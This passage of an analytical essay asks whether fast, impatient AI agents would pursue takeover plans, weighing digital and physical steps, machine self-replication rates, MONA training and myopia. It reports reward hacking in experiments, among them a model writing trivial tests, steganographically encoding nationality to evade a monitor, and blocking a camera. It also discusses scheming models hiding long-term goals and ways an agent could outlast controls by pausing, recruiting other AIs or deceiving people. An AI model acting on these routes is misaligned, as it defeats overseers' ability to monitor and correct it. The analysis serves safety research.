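Quick tests are often less reliable, so offering one can raise or lower the risk of a poisoning, depending on the agent's speed. Suppose that the agent can choose between the full one-day test and a one-hour test that detects only half of all poisons. In the original example, it uses the full test up to a speed factor of about 4,100, the quick test between about 4,100 and 30,000, and does nothing at higher speeds. It never releases an untested compound. Between 9,900 and 25,300, the quick test halves the chance of a poisoning, from 10% to 5%. But it raises the chance from zero to 5% between 4,100 and 9,900, where the agent would otherwise have waited for the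 full test, and between 25,300 and 30,000, where it would otherwise have done nothing.

### Learning by acting, and putting off repairs

The examples so far assume that the agent can learn without acting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this from cases in which only acting provides the information. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil, while biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without clearing the land where it grows. If the decision-maker can learn only by acting, the case for taking some action gets stronger.

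The amount the agent must release to learn whether the compound is poisonous is crucial. If 1% were enough, the agent could release that first and risk a loss of 0.05 instead of 5, but it would still have to wait a day before releasing the rest. With these numbers, it would start skipping the small trial at about 9,900 times human speed, the same speed at which it would start skipping the laboratory test.

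Impatience can also make an agent less willing to try anything new. Tannira and Bettencourt consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe option, which pays a fixed amount F each time, and an untried one, which always pays 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. One try reveals which. If the probability that the new option is good is q, and the discount factor per step is g, the agent tries it only if F is below

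q / (1 − g + g × q)

Suppose the new option has a 10% chance of being good and the agent makes one choice per day. At human speed and a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, the agent would try the new option even if the safe one yielded 0.99, because it would risk only one bad day for a chance at a permanent improvement. At a speed factor of 1,000, it would try the new option only if the safe one yielded less than 0.58, and at 10,000 only if the safe one yielded less than 0.17. An agent with a safe and familiar way of working would experiment less as it got faster. That is reassuring if the experiments are dangerous, but the agent would also pass up safer methods whose benefits take time to appear.

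Doing nothing is not always harmless either. The waiting rule applies to losses in reverse, and Tannira and Bettencourt show that an agent will postpone a loss for as long as the loss grows more slowly than the discount rate. They compare the result to runaway debt. For example, an agent might run a chemical plant with a leak whose repair cost doubles every week. If the agent discounts at 3% per subjective year and its speed factor is above about 1,200, it would always rather repair the leak tomorrow than today, so it would never repair it.

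## Whether a harmful plan can pay off in time

Impatience prevents a takeover only if the takeover would take longer than the agent is willing to wait. At a discount rate of 3% per subjective year, an agent that must give up one paperclip now to gain 10^30 later will wait up to about 2,300 subjective years, the time it takes for the value of a future paperclip to halve 100 times. That is about 2.3 calendar years for an agent running 1,000 times as fast as a person, and 20 hours for one running a million times as fast. Nobody can build a factory in 20 hours, but the faster agent could still do 2,300 years of thinking. How much impatience protects people therefore depends on how much of the plan the agent can carry out by thinking.

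### Digital and physical steps

A faster agent needs less wall-clock time to write software, copy itself or persuade other AIs that run at its speed. It can't speed up manufacturing, construction, cell growth or a person's decision. Denain and Rivière (2026) draw the same contrast in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, noting that a company can copy software almost instantly, but someone has to build each robot from physical components in a factory.

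Suppose a plan needs D subjective years of digital work followed by P wall-clock years of physical work. The agent then waits

D + s × P

subjective years, and it rejects the plan if this comes to more than about 2,310, which is 100 half-lives at 3%. Speed lengthens only the physical part. The table shows a plan with 10 subjective years of digital work and six months of construction.

| Speed factor | Digital work in wall-clock time | Construction in subjective time | Total delay in half-lives |
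|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 6 months | 0.5 |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 50 years | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 days | 500 years | 22 |
| 10,000 | 8.8 hours | 5,000 years | 217 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 minutes | 500,000 years | 22,000 |

The agent rejects this plan at speed factors above about 4,600. Removing all the digital work would raise that limit by only about 20. If the construction were removed instead, the plan would take 10 subjective years at every speed, and the agent would not reject it at any of them.

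How long persuasion takes depends on how quickly the listener replies. Fifty exchanges with a person who replies once a day take 50 days, or about 137,000 subjective years for an agent with a speed factor of a million. The same number of exchanges with an equally fast AI that replies after a subjective hour takes about two subjective days. A very fast, impatient agent would therefore have much more reason to recruit other AIs than to recruit people.

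Some digital steps are slow too. If an agent's chips get faster but the computers that test its programs do not, the test results become slow feedback, like laboratory results.

### How long digital projects take now

*MirrorCode*, a June 2026 benchmark from Epoch AI, tests whether AI models can rewrite an entire program to produce the same output without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the model was 6 to 49 times as fast. An attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human intervention.

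Such projects are far too short for impatience to prevent them. Even at 49 times human speed, the 14-hour project lasts only 29 subjective days, which reduces the value of its result by 0.2% at a discount rate of 3% per subjective year. The 19-day attempt would last two and a half subjective years and reduce the value by 7%. If the model and all its tools ran a thousand times faster, the 14-hour project would take 50 seconds, and the reduction would still be 0.2%.

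The benchmark may overstate the models' ability, because they had probably seen the original programs in training, though they also succeeded on several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized. Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate at the time, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A plan that depended on several such projects could therefore easily have failed for reasons unrelated to impatience.

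Completion times are also a poor measure of the speed factor. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but largely because they take fewer actions. For example, they often write code in one attempt and need to look up less. (METR's "time horizon" is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It does not measure how far ahead the model cares.) METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and a takeover would be messier than rewriting a program with a known output.

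### When power grows faster than value decays

The bound treats a takeover as one investment with one payoff. A reader of EulersApprentice's proposal objected that an agent could also become dangerous through a series of short plans, each meant to produce as many paperclips as possible within minutes.

Suppose that whatever the agent invests grows at a rate G per wall-clock year. One unit that it invests for t years is then worth

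e^((G − s × r) × t)

to the agent today. If G is greater than s × r, this value rises with t, and the agent keeps reinvesting for as long as the growth lasts. If G is smaller, it would rather spend everything now. In other words, the agent reinvests only if its power doubles in less than one half-life of value. The bound of 100 half-lives expresses the same comparison, because growing from one paperclip to 10^30 takes 100 doublings.

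In a digital example, an agent can double the efficiency of its software with one subjective year of work. At a speed factor of 1,000, each doubling takes about nine hours, so G is about 690 per wall-clock year, while s × r is 30. At a speed factor of a million, G is about 690,000 and s × r is 30,000. Speed multiplies G and s × r equally, so it doesn't change whether the agent reinvests.

For a physical example, take an agent whose factories double in number every year. G is then 0.69 however fast the agent thinks. The agent reinvests at speed factors below 23, but above that it would rather make paperclips with its factories than build more of them.

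An agent that spreads by copying itself will eventually run out of computers and need new chips. Starting from one computer, it needs only 20 doublings to fill a million. An agent too impatient to wait for a chip factory would stop growing when it ran out of computers, but a million copies might already be enough to do great harm.

The reader also pointed out that an agent might gain power without giving up any paperclips. A programming agent might get a reward for each job it finishes, and each job might leave it with access to more computers. If its access grew by 1% a day, it would have 38 times as much after a year. An agent with a speed factor of a million would gain this access even though it gives next year no weight. A takeover that would have taken months at the start might then take an hour, a delay the agent would accept. Developers could prevent this by withdrawing the access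 after each job, whatever the agent's discount rate.

The bound also does not apply to a long plan that requires no sacrifice from the agent, but making the sacrifice small extends the bound only a little. At a speed factor of a million, making the sacrifice in the first step of a takeover a thousand times smaller adds only two hours.

Others' patience could be a bigger problem. A patient person or AI could get the agent to carry out a ten-year plan by rewarding it immediately for each step, and the agent would never have to care about anything beyond the next reward.

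### How fast machines could build machines

Whether an impatient agent would build up physical power depends on how quickly factories and robots could reproduce. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates that speed from US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that robots and AI replace all workers, that production methods otherwise stay the same, and that the economy puts all its output into making more machines.

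If labor were free and factories ran around the clock with normal maintenance, the economy could grow at a rate of 0.85 per year. Paying for robots and computers lowers the rate to 0.79, costlier mining and energy lower it to 0.70, and construction delays lower it to 0.59. At that final rate, the economy doubles every 14 months. If no machine ever stopped, the final rate would be 0.95, or a doubling every nine months.

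A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for changes in production methods. Without human workers, companies would not need offices, and they could choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner. Binder's estimate then rises to between 1 and 2 per year. One reader who had analyzed a self-copying machine shop calculated a doubling time of five weeks if everything were five times smaller, since most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale.

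*The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, also starts with a doubling time of roughly a year, but predicts that it will fall as manufacturers gain experience. The essay estimates that the Earth could support about a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have built. Its middle estimate is that doubling times would fall a thousandfold by that point, to about nine hours. It also cites fruit flies, which can double their biomass every one to three days, as evidence that fast physical reproduction is possible.

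The table compares these estimates with s × r at a discount rate of 3% per subjective year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Agent reinvests at speed factors below |
|---|---|---|
| Existing production methods | 14 to 9 months | 20 to 32 |
| Methods adapted to robots | 8 to 4 months | 33 to 67 |
| Miniature machine shop | 5 weeks | 240 |
| Fruit flies | 3 days to 1 day | 2,800 to 8,400 |
| Forethought's middle estimate, after much experience | 9 hours | 23,000 |

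With anything like existing methods, an agent with a speed factor of 100 would not build factories in order to build more factories. The last row assumes that somebody has already got through the slow doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time then falls steadily to a thousandth of that over 30 doublings. All 30 would take about 4.9 years, and an agent that had to wait for them would invest only if its speed factor were no more than about 140. But if people or more patient AIs had already done the slow part, an agent 20,000 times as fast as a person could invest too. The protection from impatience would then weaken as the economy sped up, even if the agent never changed.

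Better ideas from a fast mind would help less than one might expect, because new machines take time to install. Binder illustrates this with an economy that makes a single product. If each unit of machinery makes A new units a year, and each new unit takes L years to start work, the growth rate G satisfies

G = A × e^(−G × L)

With A = 10 and a delay of three months, G is 3.8. Doubling A to 20 raises G only to 5.3, whereas without the delay G would double from 10 to 20. Robot crews could shorten some delays, but Binder lists several they can't eliminate, including the hardening of concrete, biological growth and the time a chip factory needs to lower its error rate.

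Readers of the Forethought essay disagreed about the limits on growth. One noted that current solar panels take one to four years to collect the energy needed to replace themselves, so a factory that runs on them could not double faster than that. Another replied that this is a limit of current panels, not of physics, since duckweed, a floating plant, doubles within days on sunlight. A third thought the essay underestimated superintelligence. The authors answered that some of their assumptions overstate growth, such as the assumption that people reinvest all output, when today they consume about 80% of it.

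The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts growth orders of magnitude slower than such forecasts. If that is right, impatience gives more protection against this kind of plan. At 3% annual growth, even an agent running at human speed would have no reason to reinvest.

An impatient agent that already controlled an automated economy would be a different danger. In the standard formula that Binder uses to allow for consumption, the best growth rate for such an agent is

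(G − s × r) / k

where k, usually between 1 and 2, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. With G = 0.95 and k = 1.5, this rate is 0.43 at a speed factor of 10, so the agent would expand the economy by about 54% a year. Above a speed factor of 32, the result is negative, and the agent would let the machines wear out while it used up what they made.

### Plans that use what already exists

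An agent can grow faster than the whole economy by buying machines that others have made. Binder (2026) calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour could pay for itself in six weeks. That purchase is worthwhile for an agent with a speed factor of up to about 290, roughly ten times the limit for expanding the whole economy. But this would work only while sellers had robots to spare, and Binder expects a boom to raise prices at first. Even electricity generation would take about four years to double.

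Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand suddenly became enormous at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million. Building a new factory would take six to nine months in China and often more than two years in the West. These figures assume that ordinary people run the expansion, so a very capable AI might expand production faster. A takeover that needed three years to build a robot workforce would fail the 100 half-lives test at speed factors above about 770.

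But an agent may not need robots of its own. Forethought expects the first stage of rapid industrial growth to use human workers under AI direction, and an agent could pay or deceive people into doing the physical work. They would work at human speed, but the agent would not have to wait for a robot factory. Stealing control of existing machines could be even faster. If the agent could do that with software alone, it would not have to wait for the doublings, and speeding up the agent would not make the theft less attractive.

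## Whether training can produce a short-sighted agent

Developers can't set a language model's discount rate directly. They choose which rewards training credits to which actions, and the model may learn something other than what they intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin. Similarly, an agent trained only on near-term rewards might come to care about something much further in the future.

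### Crediting each step with its own reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. At step i, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

r(i) + g × r(i+1) + g^2 × r(i+2) + …

where r(i) is the reward for step i and g is the discount factor. If something the agent does at step 1 makes a large reward possible at step 50, training strengthens that action, even if nobody understands how one led to the other. Myopic optimization, the extreme form of myopic training, sets g to zero and keeps only r(i).

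An agent trained that way would be bad at anything that takes preparation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, propose a remedy in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer estimates how much each action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and the agent maximizes

r(i) + A(i)

where A(i) is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn the first step of a long plan, but only if the overseer sees the point of it.

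MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have caught. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent could still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, for example through flattery.

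### Three tests of MONA

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model solved short programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten test cases, which another language model scored for correctness but not for coverage. Then it wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was cheating. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list, and it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

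In the second test, the model summarized a loan application and then decided from the summary alone whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had invented the data so that an applicant's income and expenses predicted the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. With +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the swap did not affect its performance.

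The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then collect a reward for both boxes. Heath (2026) gives the final rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data that the DeepMind team released. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

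MONA might have worked only because its agents never happened to try cheating. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. It generally cheated more when it looked further ahead, though it could safely look further if blocking the camera took more boxes.

That relationship does not always hold. In a small decision problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead ends up with 91, and one that looks two steps ahead ends up with −91. A short-sighted agent can also carry out the first half of a hack because that half happens to be rewarded immediately.

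All three tests were simple, and the researchers had built an opportunity to cheat into each. In a fourth test, two agents bid against each other in auctions. It was inconclusive because even with ordinary training, the agents never settled into the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but could not produce them, partly because language-model agents were still too weak when the project began.

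### Where the foresight comes from

MONA relies on the overseer, rather than the training algorithm, to look ahead, so it is only as good as the overseer's approval. The overseer must also base that approval on judgment rather than on observed outcomes. In a variation on the loan test, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The cheating returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy.

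Farquhar and colleagues rank possible sources of approval by how much they depend on outcomes. A person's own prediction of whether an action will help is among the safest. A prediction market is riskier because traders might notice that a summary secretly reveals nationality, expect a high score and bid the price up. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it. If the overseer plays out the whole task and rewards the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

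Filan suggested a way that even a person's prediction could fail. Suppose an AI makes a chemical that leaves its supervisor slightly woozy and pleased. The supervisor imagines being pleased later and so approves now, which pushes the AI toward stronger versions. Lindner agreed that MONA would fail there but thought such cases would be rare, because the supervisor would have to foresee the good result but not the bad way it comes about.

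People can't judge every step of a long training run, so developers would probably train a model to imitate human approval. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox, using one classifier to predict the chance of intended behavior, another to predict the chance of cheating, and the difference between the two as the approval signal. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. The lack of cheating is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat. The agent had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath concedes that the approval signal may also have been too poor to teach it anything.

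How much performance a MONA agent loses also depends on the overseer. If the overseer's approval perfectly reflects an expert's long-run prospects, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert. But it won't learn brilliant plans that the overseer can't appreciate. For example, Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a move that baffled top players in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

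Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example was too pessimistic, because experts took the move seriously once they saw it. Other innovations by Go programs make sense to people only about ten moves later, but that is still a small part of a 200-move game. Lindner similarly said that in research he often recognizes a good proposal that he would not have thought of himself. The DeepMind team nevertheless thinks MONA is probably unnecessary for present systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct.

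### Steps and seconds

The formula r(i) + A(i) does not specify how long a step lasts. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, which might take a millisecond or a month. Lindner suggested letting an agent work for an hour instead of a day before someone judges its approach. Generally, he would choose the longest step in which the model could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from.

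Speed makes that rule harder to follow. At a speed factor of 1,000, a step lasting one clock hour gives the agent about six weeks of subjective time, which could be enough to complete a harmful digital project. Developers could instead end the step after one subjective hour, but then the overseer can't keep up. The table shows what happens if a person takes ten minutes to judge each subjective hour of work and the agent waits for the verdict.

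| Speed factor | Time to do one step | Share of time spent waiting | Overall speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 14% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 63% | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | 99.4% | 5.96 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 milliseconds | Nearly all | 6.0 |

Because people approve each step of training, the agent can't learn at more than six times human speed, however fast it is. The same limit applies to later use only if people want to approve each step there too. An automated overseer would remove the limit, so Heath's disappointing result matters more for fast agents than for slow ones.

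MONA also differs from wall-clock myopia in that it does not penalize waiting. It ignores rewards for later steps, but it does not shrink the reward for the present step if that reward arrives late. For example, if the overseer approves of testing a new compound before release, the agent gets full credit for requesting the test whether the result takes a second or a week, so MONA training gives it no reason to skip the test.

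The reverse is less comforting. MONA doesn't rule out long plans as such, only those whose steps the overseer would not approve.

In an intermediate version, the agent counts rewards in full for a fixed number of steps and ignores later ones, however large. It also counts the overseer's approval of where it ends up. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would instead sacrifice 1 unit of reward for a prize of 10^30 up to about 6,900 steps away. With the fixed cut-off, later rewards may still influence the agent, because its best action now depends on what it will do at the next step, when its window will reach one step further. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects are hard to predict.

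### How a myopic agent could still act for the long term

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an online essay, examines "time-limited myopic" agents, which give no weight to anything after the present step. Its standard example is an agent that imitates a person. It would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier, for instance by giving the person a simple plan so that their next actions would be easy to copy. The essay distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, in which the agent's own reasoning is short-sighted. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and according to the essay, nobody has precisely defined myopic cognition.

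Even an agent that truly wants only its present reward could act for the future. The essay imagines a button that gives the agent 1 unit of reward now and costs it 10 in the next episode. Refraining resembles deception, which also trades reward now for more later, so a safe agent should press. The essay describes four reasons why a myopic one might not:

- The agent may expect its earlier and later selves to reason exactly as it does. If they all press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if they all refrain, each gets 0. Refraining is then better for the present self too.
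- It may not know which step it is at. If pressing costs 10 to every self after step 1,000, and the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past that step, it expects to lose more than it gains.
- It may suspect that an earlier self is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. It could then pay a small price to benefit that earlier self and improve its chances of existing.
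- It may have a different goal. An agent that wants only to avoid pressing the button at this moment is perfectly myopic and never presses. In fact, some myopic goal fits any sequence of actions whatever.

The essay considers the last problem unlikely to matter in practice, because a goal such as "do well in training" is more complicated than most goals that training would produce. The other problems depend on how the agent reasons about itself, and speed doesn't prevent them. An agent that takes a thousand steps a second passes step 1,000 after one second, so if it loses count, it should assume it is probably past that step. And if its selves at successive steps cooperate, they could pursue a plan that lasts for years, although none of them cares about the next second.

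One reader of the essay expected current training methods to discourage this kind of cooperation if the training included suitable dilemmas. Carlsmith's report on scheming describes similar experiments that Krueger and colleagues ran in 2020. Each day, a simple agent could take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Agents trained by policy gradients, which directly strengthen actions that earn more reward, learned to take the 1 unit for themselves.

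The designers set the discount factor to zero, so training ignored rewards on later days. Some agents trained by Q-learning still learned to give to the next day almost 90% of the time, in effect investing in the future. Q-learning scores each action by the average reward that has come with it. An agent that usually gives has usually received a gift from the day before, so giving appears to earn a high reward.

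### The period that training rewards and the period the agent cares about

Carlsmith uses such cases to distinguish two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit developers find natural, such as one game of chess or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. A training run from January to July cannot punish a model for ignoring what happens after July, so its incentivized episode is at most six months.

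A model's time horizon can also be longer than developers suppose. Language models first learn by predicting the next token, which looks like a very short task. But the computation for one token also feeds into later ones, so training rewards the model for preparing for them.

Training a model on a short task may not give it short-term goals. Suppose developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible within the ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If it never has a chance during training to give up coins now for more coins later, both goals earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which goal the model learns.

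Carlsmith thinks training could easily produce the longer goal, since goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a math problem might still care whether somebody solves it after that. The goal could also become longer-term later, when a model with a jumble of impulses in favor of coins reflects on what it really wants. Reflection sometimes leads people to very long-term goals, although many people never reflect in this way, and others do but stay focused on the near future.

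Training might even directly give a model longer-term goals. A model with a distant goal has a reason to earn high reward now, so that developers leave it unchanged, and training might favor the distant goal for that reason. Carlsmith is unsure this would happen, because training works by tiny adjustments that must each improve the reward. It is hard to see what tiny change to the brain of someone who wants to spend the evening with family would make that person care mainly about the distant future.

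Developers may also want agents to have long-term goals. They can't train a model on thousands of attempts to maximize a company's profit over a year, because each attempt would take a year. They could instead reward it today for actions they expect to raise next year's profit, as Carlsmith notes, and hope it comes to care about that profit. The overseer's approval in MONA is a reward of this kind. So although MONA removes the direct incentive to plan ahead, it might teach an agent to value distant results if the overseer's predictions are good enough that aiming for those results is the best way to earn approval.

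Training may also make a model short-sighted, because it never directly requires concern for anything beyond the episode and penalizes such concern whenever it reduces reward. If the model with the math problem spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would score badly. Developers can also offer a model the chance to give up some coins now for more later, and train it to refuse. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a distant goal might refuse the trade in order to hide that goal.

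A model may measure time in what Carlsmith calls "model time", counted in tokens, simulated steps or clicks, rather than in calendar time. For instance, it might learn to finish any task within 100 clicks. Carlsmith suspects that measuring time this way makes goals beyond the episode more likely, because a goal stays within the episode only if it has a limit in calendar time.

Measuring the horizon in model time can also shorten it in clock time for a fast agent. A limit of 10,000 tokens lasts 200 seconds at 50 tokens per second and about 13 seconds at 750. But model time passes only while the model is producing tokens. If the agent sends a request to the laboratory and waits a day for the answer without producing anything, the wait uses none of its 10,000 tokens.

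### Discounts and penalties on tokens

Much language model training already has a short horizon. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually reward a model for a single response, and Lindner called this "kind of MONA already". Training on math and programming often gives one reward at the end, 1 if an automatic checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Without a discount, a correct answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning earns as much as one after 100, and responses tend to grow longer during training.

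Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) tried adding a discount in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. If a model uses K tokens of reasoning to reach a correct answer, its reward for correctness is

g^K

They prove that if g is close enough to 1, the best strategy is the shortest of the most accurate strategies available. For example, a strategy that is right 90% of the time after 1,000 tokens earns more reward than one that is right 80% of the time after 200 tokens only if 0.9 × g^1000 is greater than 0.8 × g^200, which requires g to be above about 0.99985. With g = 0.999, the model would learn the 200-token strategy.

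In the experiments, responses became much shorter with little loss of accuracy, and sometimes with a gain.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Average tokens without discount | Average tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, grade-school math | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, grade-school math | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harder math (MATH) | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
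| Phi-4, AIME 2025 competition | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Part of this success comes from choosing g well. Ayoub and colleagues tried several values, kept those that didn't reduce accuracy in training, and reported the one with the shortest responses. In a separate experiment, steeper discounts shortened responses further but could make the model less accurate. They also had to limit how quickly the model changed, because it could otherwise learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. When they discounted the final answer as well as the reasoning, the model sometimes left zeros off long numbers.

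A discount per token penalizes a fast agent for thinking rather than for waiting, even though tokens are a measure of subjective time. Suppose g = 0.9999 per token and the agent produces 1,000 tokens per second. If it uses 50 tokens to ask the laboratory for a test and then pauses for a day, the eventual reward keeps 99.5% of its value. If it instead reasons for 10,000 tokens to work out the answer, which takes ten seconds, the reward keeps 37%, so the agent would much rather wait a day for the test.

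The result changes if the agent can't pause. If it used ten tokens every second to check whether the test was done, that would come to 864,000 tokens in a day, and the discount would reduce the reward to almost nothing. Whether a per-token discount makes an agent short-sighted in wall-clock time therefore depends on how the software handles waiting.

A reward for low latency, meaning a short delay on the clock, would have the opposite effect. Suppose the reward halves for every hour a task takes. Ten seconds of reasoning then reduces the reward by 0.2%, while the day in the laboratory reduces it to about one part in 17 million. An agent trained on such a reward would have a strong reason to guess instead of testing. But making the agent think faster would not increase the penalty for the day's wait, because the penalty depends on clock time.

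### Finishing quickly and caring less about the future

An agent can hurry without valuing the future any less. Instead of discounting the reward, developers could subtract a small penalty c for each token, so that a correct answer after K tokens earns 1 − c × K. With c = 0.0001, a correct answer after 200 tokens earns 0.98, almost the same as with a discount factor of 0.9999. Ayoub and colleagues note that small penalties lead to the same ranking as discounting, with accuracy first and length second. A model's behavior on math problems can't show whether it learned to save tokens or to care less about late results, because it never had to choose between a benefit this year and a larger one next year.

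The difference matters when an action could do harm later. In the earlier example, a compound has a 10% chance of being poisonous. For an agent that doesn't discount, releasing the compound untested is worth 0.35 and testing it first is worth 0.85. If the agent also loses c units for each day before it finishes the job, the one-day delay reduces the value of testing to 0.85 − c, so the agent skips the test if c is more than 0.5.

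If the loss from poison rises from 5 to 1,000, the hurried agent never releases the compound untested, however large its penalty for delay, because the possible harm keeps its full weight. If the penalty exceeds 0.85 per day, it abandons the project. An agent that discounts by subjective time, and receives its gain at release and the harm a day later, would still release the compound untested if it ran fast enough, because it would give the harm hardly any weight.

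This protection works only if the agent has learned to care about the poison. If the people who reward it judge its work on the day it finishes, before anyone falls ill, pressure to be quick can teach it to skip checks even if it doesn't discount the future. Something like this happened in the MONA programming test. The reward included a penalty of 0.002 for each character of code, so a program that sorted the list was eight characters longer and lost 0.016 in reward. Farquhar and colleagues think this penalty probably strengthened the model's habit of returning the list unchanged, which passed every test the model had written for itself.

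## Whether an impatient agent would stay impatient

Even if developers successfully train an agent to discount by subjective time, it might not behave impatiently for long. It could stop thinking while it waits, alter the clock its discount depends on, rewrite its preferences, or build a more patient agent.

### Pausing during a wait

An agent that discounts by subjective time discounts a future result only for the time it spends thinking before the result arrives. If it switches itself off while it waits, the delay does not reduce the result's value to it.

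The idea came up in a LessWrong question thread about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. In the exchange *Do you know how many lives lost to measles one corpsicle costs?*, participants compared saving a few people for billions of years with saving thousands from measles for a few decades. One suggested a discount rate of about 1% a year, which raised the question of whether to count calendar years or subjective ones. If the rate applies to subjective years, a thousand years in the freezer make no difference, and a year of life loses half its value only after about 72 years awake. One participant concluded that anybody who can freeze or slow down their mind should do so, because distant rewards would then matter much more to them.

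*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) applies similar reasoning to alien civilizations. Computing takes less energy in a colder universe, so a civilization could do up to 10^30 times as much computing if it saved its energy until the universe had almost finished cooling, more than a trillion years from now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a civilization that stayed awake would wait only about 2,300 years for that gain. If it slept, the whole wait would feel like an instant.

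The same reasoning applies to the agent that can release a new compound at once or test it for a day first. At 15,000 times human speed, it gave a result one day away a weight of only 0.29, so it released the compound untested. If it pauses during the test and again until the gain arrives, testing is worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 and an untested release 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, the same as for a patient agent, so it tests. It would still choose to test if it spent up to 27 subjective years of the test thinking, which is about 14 minutes at a million times human speed.

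Unfortunately, pausing works equally well for a takeover. An agent with speed factor s that is awake for a fraction f of a wait discounts the wait as if its speed factor were f × s. At a speed factor of a million, an agent reaches the limit of 100 half-lives after 20 hours awake, so one that never paused would reject a takeover that needed six months of construction. An agent that could pause might spread those 20 hours over the six months and check on the work for six and a half minutes a day.

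Pausing would also weaken the proposal to govern steep discounters through trade, because it assumed they would spend what they earned. An agent could instead lend its money at 5% a year, pause for a century and wake up 130 times as rich. A participant in the cryonics thread likewise expected slow minds to become lenders and fast ones borrowers. Another doubted they would deal with each other directly, because a slow lender couldn't keep track of which borrowers to trust. A paused lender would have the same problem.

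Sandberg and colleagues argue that pausing is rational if it carries little risk and sacrifices nothing else of value, and if the civilization's members can coordinate. Each condition could fail for an AI agent.

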